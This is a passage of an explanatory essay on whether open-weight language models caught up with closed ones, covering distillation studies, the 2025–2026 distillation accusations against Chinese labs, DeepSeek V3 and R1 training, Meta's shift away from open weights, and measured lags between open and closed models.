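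Programmers who discussed the paper online raised two good objections. The first was that the team had tried one simple method and drawn conclusions about a whole class of methods that was changing quickly. The second was that imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task had worked. Most businesses don't need a general chatbot, so a small model that does one job well may be all they want. Some readers also thought nobody had expected a 13-billion-parameter model to match ChatGPT on every task, though others replied by quoting Sernau's memo.

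The researchers had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that they had only trained models to reproduce ChatGPT's text, and that having ChatGPT judge a model's answers during reinforcement learning might work better, as might choosing prompts more carefully. They noted that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead. Their evidence about better base models came only from larger ones, and they did not tune the 30B or 65B versions of LLaMA.

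### Copying the reasoning as well as the answer

In *Orca* (June 2023), Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft tuned LLaMA-13B on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, after instructing those models to explain their reasoning step by step. Orca scored 49.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while ChatGPT scored 48.9% and Vicuna-13B 23.3%. On AGIEval, a set of questions from exams such as the American law school admission test, Orca scored 41.7% and ChatGPT 47.2%.

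Orca and Vicuna used the same base model, so the difference between them must come from the tuning. It is less clear how general the improvement was. Microsoft took Orca's prompts from a large collection of academic language tasks, which resemble benchmark questions much more than ShareGPT conversations do. So Orca may be closer to Berkeley's narrow imitation, applied to many tasks at once, than to its broad imitation.

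Stronger evidence came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions that had passed a check for correctness. It then fine-tuned smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on these examples. The table gives the fine-tuned models' scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

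| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% |

This was much more than a change of style, because a confident tone doesn't make a competition answer correct. DeepSeek also trained the same 32B Qwen base model by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, so that it learned from its own successful attempts at problems. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, 25.6 points below the one trained on R1's solutions.

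The Berkeley findings still help explain the pattern. The training examples included a lot of mathematics, where the gains were most striking. The 7B model beat GPT-4o by 46 points on AIME but only matched it on GPQA, which requires a good deal of scientific knowledge. Scores also rose with the size of the base model, even though all the students were trained on the same examples. By 2025, open base models were far stronger than LLaMA had been, so fine-tuning had more ability to bring out.

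In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues studied what a student model learns from worked solutions. They tuned a 32B Qwen model on only 17,000 long solutions, and its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, while deleting or shuffling the steps lowered it much more. The student apparently learned how to work through a problem, for example by checking a result and going back to try another approach, rather than new mathematical facts. For a model that already knows the mathematics, a good style of reasoning is a large part of the ability, so style and ability are less distinct than they seemed in 2023.

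Li, Yue and colleagues found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) that models with three billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning or from very strong teachers. They often learned more from shorter, simpler solutions. DeepSeek's 1.5B model did improve, but it started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and it was trained on 800,000 examples.

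Reinforcement learning also gives developers who are behind a new way to save money. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, its developer must generate about 100 attempts, on average, to get one success to train on. Once a stronger model solves the problem reliably, a competitor can get a usable solution from that model and pay for one answer instead of about 100 attempts.

### What American companies alleged in 2025 and 2026

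Companies loosely call this practice distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, separates authorised from adversarial distillation and describes the technique as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss". That claim is much stronger than the Berkeley team's results would have supported in 2023.

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about DeepSeek soon after R1 came out. In a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Yusuf Mahmood, a think-tank researcher, told the same committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

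DeepSeek's researchers had already denied the central charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. They said R1 had not learned by copying examples from other companies' models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They conceded that the base model, trained on web pages, had probably absorbed some AI-written text, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*. People post so much chatbot text online that a developer can collect a competitor's output without seeking it out.

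Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It said three Chinese companies had broken its terms by holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, using software tools and reasoning. Anthropic also said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, which is close to the method the Berkeley researchers had suggested but not tried.

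Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If these details are accurate, they are good evidence of who sent the requests and why.

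They are much weaker evidence for Anthropic's further claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same base model with and without Claude's answers, much as DeepSeek did when it compared training on R1's solutions with reinforcement learning. Only the accused companies could run that test on their own models. The counts don't settle the question either. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the examples it used to tune its small models, but Li, Cao and colleagues needed only 17,000 examples to make a large difference.

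American officials have gone further than Anthropic. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies said DeepSeek had used distillation to train R1 and the earlier V3, which contradicts DeepSeek's account. They put the total at billions of tokens, which is a lot of fine-tuning data but could not have replaced pretraining, since developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens.

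In June 2026, Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba of carrying out the largest such campaign against it so far. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, quoted the technology researcher Tian Feng, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

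Little of the evidence is public in the dispute over whether Moonshot distilled Kimi K3, an open-weight model released on 16 July 2026, from other companies' models. CyberScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable but did not explain how the government knew. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3.

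China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The second argument does not support the denial, though borrowing does run in both directions. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Those developers were using weights that the Chinese companies had chosen to publish, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the distillation they complain about.

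On 30 September OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract its models' private reasoning. OpenAI has good reason to guard this reasoning, given what DeepSeek's small models learned from R1's. OpenAI said people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it gave no technical evidence for this, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

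Even if OpenAI is right about who was responsible for this campaign, most of what they obtained came too late to have shaped K3. By Johnson's account, OpenAI saw only low-level activity on 1 July, and the volume grew until 24 and 25 July, when it counted 16,000 prompts. Moonshot had released K3 more than a week before that peak, though it could have used the later material for another model.

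## Did later open models stop depending on the leading companies?

Open developers needed the leaked LLaMA for only a few months. On 25 May 2023, three weeks after the memo became public, the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B, which it had pretrained itself. On 18 July Meta made the weights of Llama 2 free to download. The licence allowed commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta first. LMSYS moved Vicuna to Llama 2 the following month.

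Llama 2 also did not depend on OpenAI's text. Meta paid people for about 27,500 written responses and more than a million comparisons, well above the minimums Lambert had given. Few others could have afforded that. Meta also restricted its model much as OpenAI restricted its own, with a licence that forbade developers to use Llama 2's answers to improve other language models.

Llama 2 was still well behind ChatGPT. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis, which had published the memo, compared the two using an average of benchmarks in which 100 is the best result of the time. Llama 2-70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Yet three months before Llama 2 came out, Sernau had thought the best open models were nearly level with ChatGPT, even though they were built on weaker base models.

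Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that had raised €105 million before it had a product, released Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023 and allowed commercial use. Mistral pretrained the model from scratch, without Meta's weights, but it drew on a good deal of experience from the leading companies. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-written Meta's LLaMA paper, and the third, Arthur Mensch, came from Google DeepMind.

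Mistral 7B was strong for its size. It scores 111.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, while Llama 2-13B scores 105.3. Llama 2-70B, which has ten times as many parameters as Mistral 7B, scores 113.1, and the difference between their scores is within the margin of error.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek is the best evidence against the claim that open developers invent little. The Chinese company was funded by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also started. Its first language model, released in late 2023, largely followed LLaMA's published design, though DeepSeek trained its own weights. By the time it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it had redesigned much of the model to use less computation and memory.

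V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts. A learned selector picks eight of them for each token, and one additional expert always runs. Google's researchers had developed this general approach, called a mixture of experts, years earlier. DeepSeek used more and smaller experts than usual, and found a new way to keep the selector from overusing a few of them.

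DeepSeek's method of saving memory was more original. A language model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token and uses them to generate the next one. With V3's dimensions, an ordinary design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress them into 576, about 57 times fewer, and to work from the compressed version. It had introduced this technique in V2, in May 2024. For V3, it also did most of the multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the standard 16-bit ones, which few developers had reported doing on such a large model.

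A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion parameters in use, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI gives the same figure and estimates that OpenAI used more than six times as much for GPT-4. V3 nevertheless scores 133.1 on Epoch's index, compared with 126.0 for the original GPT-4. DeepSeek did have the advantage of working 21 months later and could use research that others had published in between.

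DeepSeek's technical report lists 2.664 million hours of processor time for pretraining, or about 54 days on the company's 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips weakened to comply with American export rules. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to estimate a cost of $5.576 million.

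Newspapers around the world quoted this figure as the price of building V3, or even of building DeepSeek's chatbot. DeepSeek had said it covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data collection and chip purchases. Meta's whole LLaMA project used about 3.4 times as much electricity as its final training runs. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek, its computing alone would have cost about $19 million. Even the figure for the final run is nearly 56,000 times the $100 that Sernau gave as the cost of a LoRA update.

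### How R1 learned to reason

In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3's base model into R1, the reasoning model whose worked solutions later improved smaller models. It used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests.
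2. It writes a group of attempts, 16 in R1's case.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each r and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. The software adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the attempts with positive advantages and less likely to write the others. It limits the size of each change.

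Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one has about −0.6. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the method works only on a base model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one more reason pretraining matters.

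DeepSeek first tried this on V3's base model without showing it any worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps without having seen examples of that. But its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, mostly filtered solutions from that stage, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The computing for all this cost about $294,000 at the same assumed rental price, on top of the cost of V3.

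OpenAI almost certainly had something similar first. On 12 September 2024, four months before R1, it released o1-preview and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. It showed that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to reason, but it published neither the algorithm nor the data, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek's researchers therefore had the advantage of knowing that the approach could work, but they still had to work out how to do it. Soon after R1's release, Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is good evidence because he had reason to play down a competitor's originality, though OpenAI also came to suspect DeepSeek of training on its models' answers.

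Part of the method was public before o1. DeepSeek had described GRPO in a paper on mathematical models in February 2024. GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm OpenAI published in 2017, which trains a second network to predict how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory a second network would need. In November 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, also published a recipe that rewarded a model for answers a program could check. One of the researchers was Lambert, who had joined Ai2 after writing his reply to the memo.

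DeepSeek demonstrated the ability later than OpenAI but explained more about how to produce it. Competitors could use that explanation at once, whereas they had learned little more from o1 than what to aim for. But DeepSeek had a hedge fund's money and thousands of processors, so it resembled Meta or OpenAI much more than the students and hobbyists Sernau expected to win.

### Who pays for the base model

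| Model | Who paid for pretraining | Starting weights | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Meta | Its own | Strong weights that businesses could use |
| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Mistral's investors | Its own | High scores for a small model |
| OLMo, February 2024 | Ai2, a non-profit | Its own | Public data, code and training records |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | A hedge fund | Its own | Compressed memory; 8-bit training |
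| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | The same hedge fund | DeepSeek-V3's | A published recipe for training a reasoning model |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | OpenAI | Its own | OpenAI's first open-weight language model since 2019 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot AI's investors | Its own | Scale: 2.8 trillion parameters |

None of these developers started from another organisation's weights, and some had never needed LLaMA. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* traces the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai back to March 2021, almost two years before Meta announced LLaMA. An early member of the family, ChatGLM-6B, came fifth in LMSYS's ranking of May 2023. Dependence on the leaked LLaMA weights lasted a few months in 2023 and was mostly limited to the projects that Sernau listed.

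Open models still depend on somebody's large budget. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 12 times as much computing for V4-Pro, released in April 2026, as Meta used for Llama 2-70B. The best open models have also become very large, although Sernau had expected small models to win. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the 13B model Vicuna was built on.

OLMo comes closest to what programmers traditionally mean by open source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models released with their training data and code, and lists OLMo as an example. Outsiders can therefore check what it was trained on. Ai2 pretrained the model itself, but Tülu 3, the tuning recipe it has used for later versions, includes examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outsiders can't check most open models this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined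 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a Swiss consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released everything, so public money can also fund open models.

Open developers who used gpt-oss depended directly on a leading company, because OpenAI made the model. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 two days later, keeping that model's weights private. On Epoch's index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 and 142.8 for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. The gap with GPT-5 reflects OpenAI's decision to release the weights of a weaker model, rather than a delay in catching up with another company.

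The Kimi models show more exchange among open developers than the critics of 2023 expected. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's compressed memory and its arrangement of experts. It trained the model with Muon, a method for adjusting weights that a small group of researchers outside the leading companies had published in late 2024. Moonshot modified the method to keep it stable in a very large training run. This resembles the accumulation of improvements that Sernau had described, except that it happened through published research, and each developer still had to pay for its own pretraining.

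*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that K3 was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4, so Moonshot had no published model of that size to start from. Interconnects described K3 as a different kind of achievement from R1, because DeepSeek had moved to reasoning models faster than many American companies, whereas Moonshot had scaled up known methods well with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December.

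### Meta's change of course

A company that pays for base models can stop giving them away. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists four from Meta between February 2023 and July 2024. From then until August 2026, it lists eleven more, ten of them from Chinese companies and none from Meta. Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model disappointed many developers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then rebuilt the company's AI organisation at great expense.

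Meta's new superintelligence group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but withheld the weights. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's open-source strategy. Fortune (2026) noted that Muse Spark was even more restricted than rivals' paid models, because outside developers could use it only through a private preview. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

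Meta has since released some of its models openly. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. The licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. Meta advertised that people could run it at home on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is far more powerful hardware than the Raspberry Pi Sernau mentioned.

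Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced the two models the company considers its most capable, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta sells access to them but has not released their weights. It could hardly have called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model if it had. Meta now releases the weights of a good model while keeping a better one closed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

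### How far behind are open models?

"Fast follower" is partly a claim about time, and researchers can measure that part. An open model's lag at release is the time from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the same index to the day the open model's weights became public. The lag is negative if the open model reached that score first.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this calculation with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When they were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

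In cybersecurity the lag is about twice as long. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and Jaeho Lee for Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Some of the difference from Raschka's result comes from timing, since Moonshot did not release Kimi K3.1 Pro until nearly three weeks later, but most of it probably comes from the subject. An index that covers many skills can hide a weakness in one of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a lag of four to seven months for two slightly earlier models, down from six to ten months through most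 of 2025.

The estimated lag also depends on how ties are counted. Epoch AI averaged the lag in general ability over every day from January to late May 2026. It got four months when it counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was significantly better, which it tested by repeatedly resampling the benchmark scores. When it required the open model to score strictly higher, it got six months from the same data.

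Open models may also do better on tests their developers can see. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers tune their models more aggressively for public tests. All these measurements also leave out models that closed companies have built but not released. Both problems make the published lags too short, so three months is better read as a lower estimate than a typical one.

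A lag of three to seven months is short, but it doesn't show that the open developers copied anything. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. That gap would be the same whether DeepSeek had worked out the method alone, taken hints from OpenAI's announcement, or trained on OpenAI's answers. By Raschka's measure, R1 had a much longer lag than Llama 3.1 405B, even though R1 was the more inventive model. Meta had deliberately chosen a conventional design for Llama and used more than eleven times as much computing as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.
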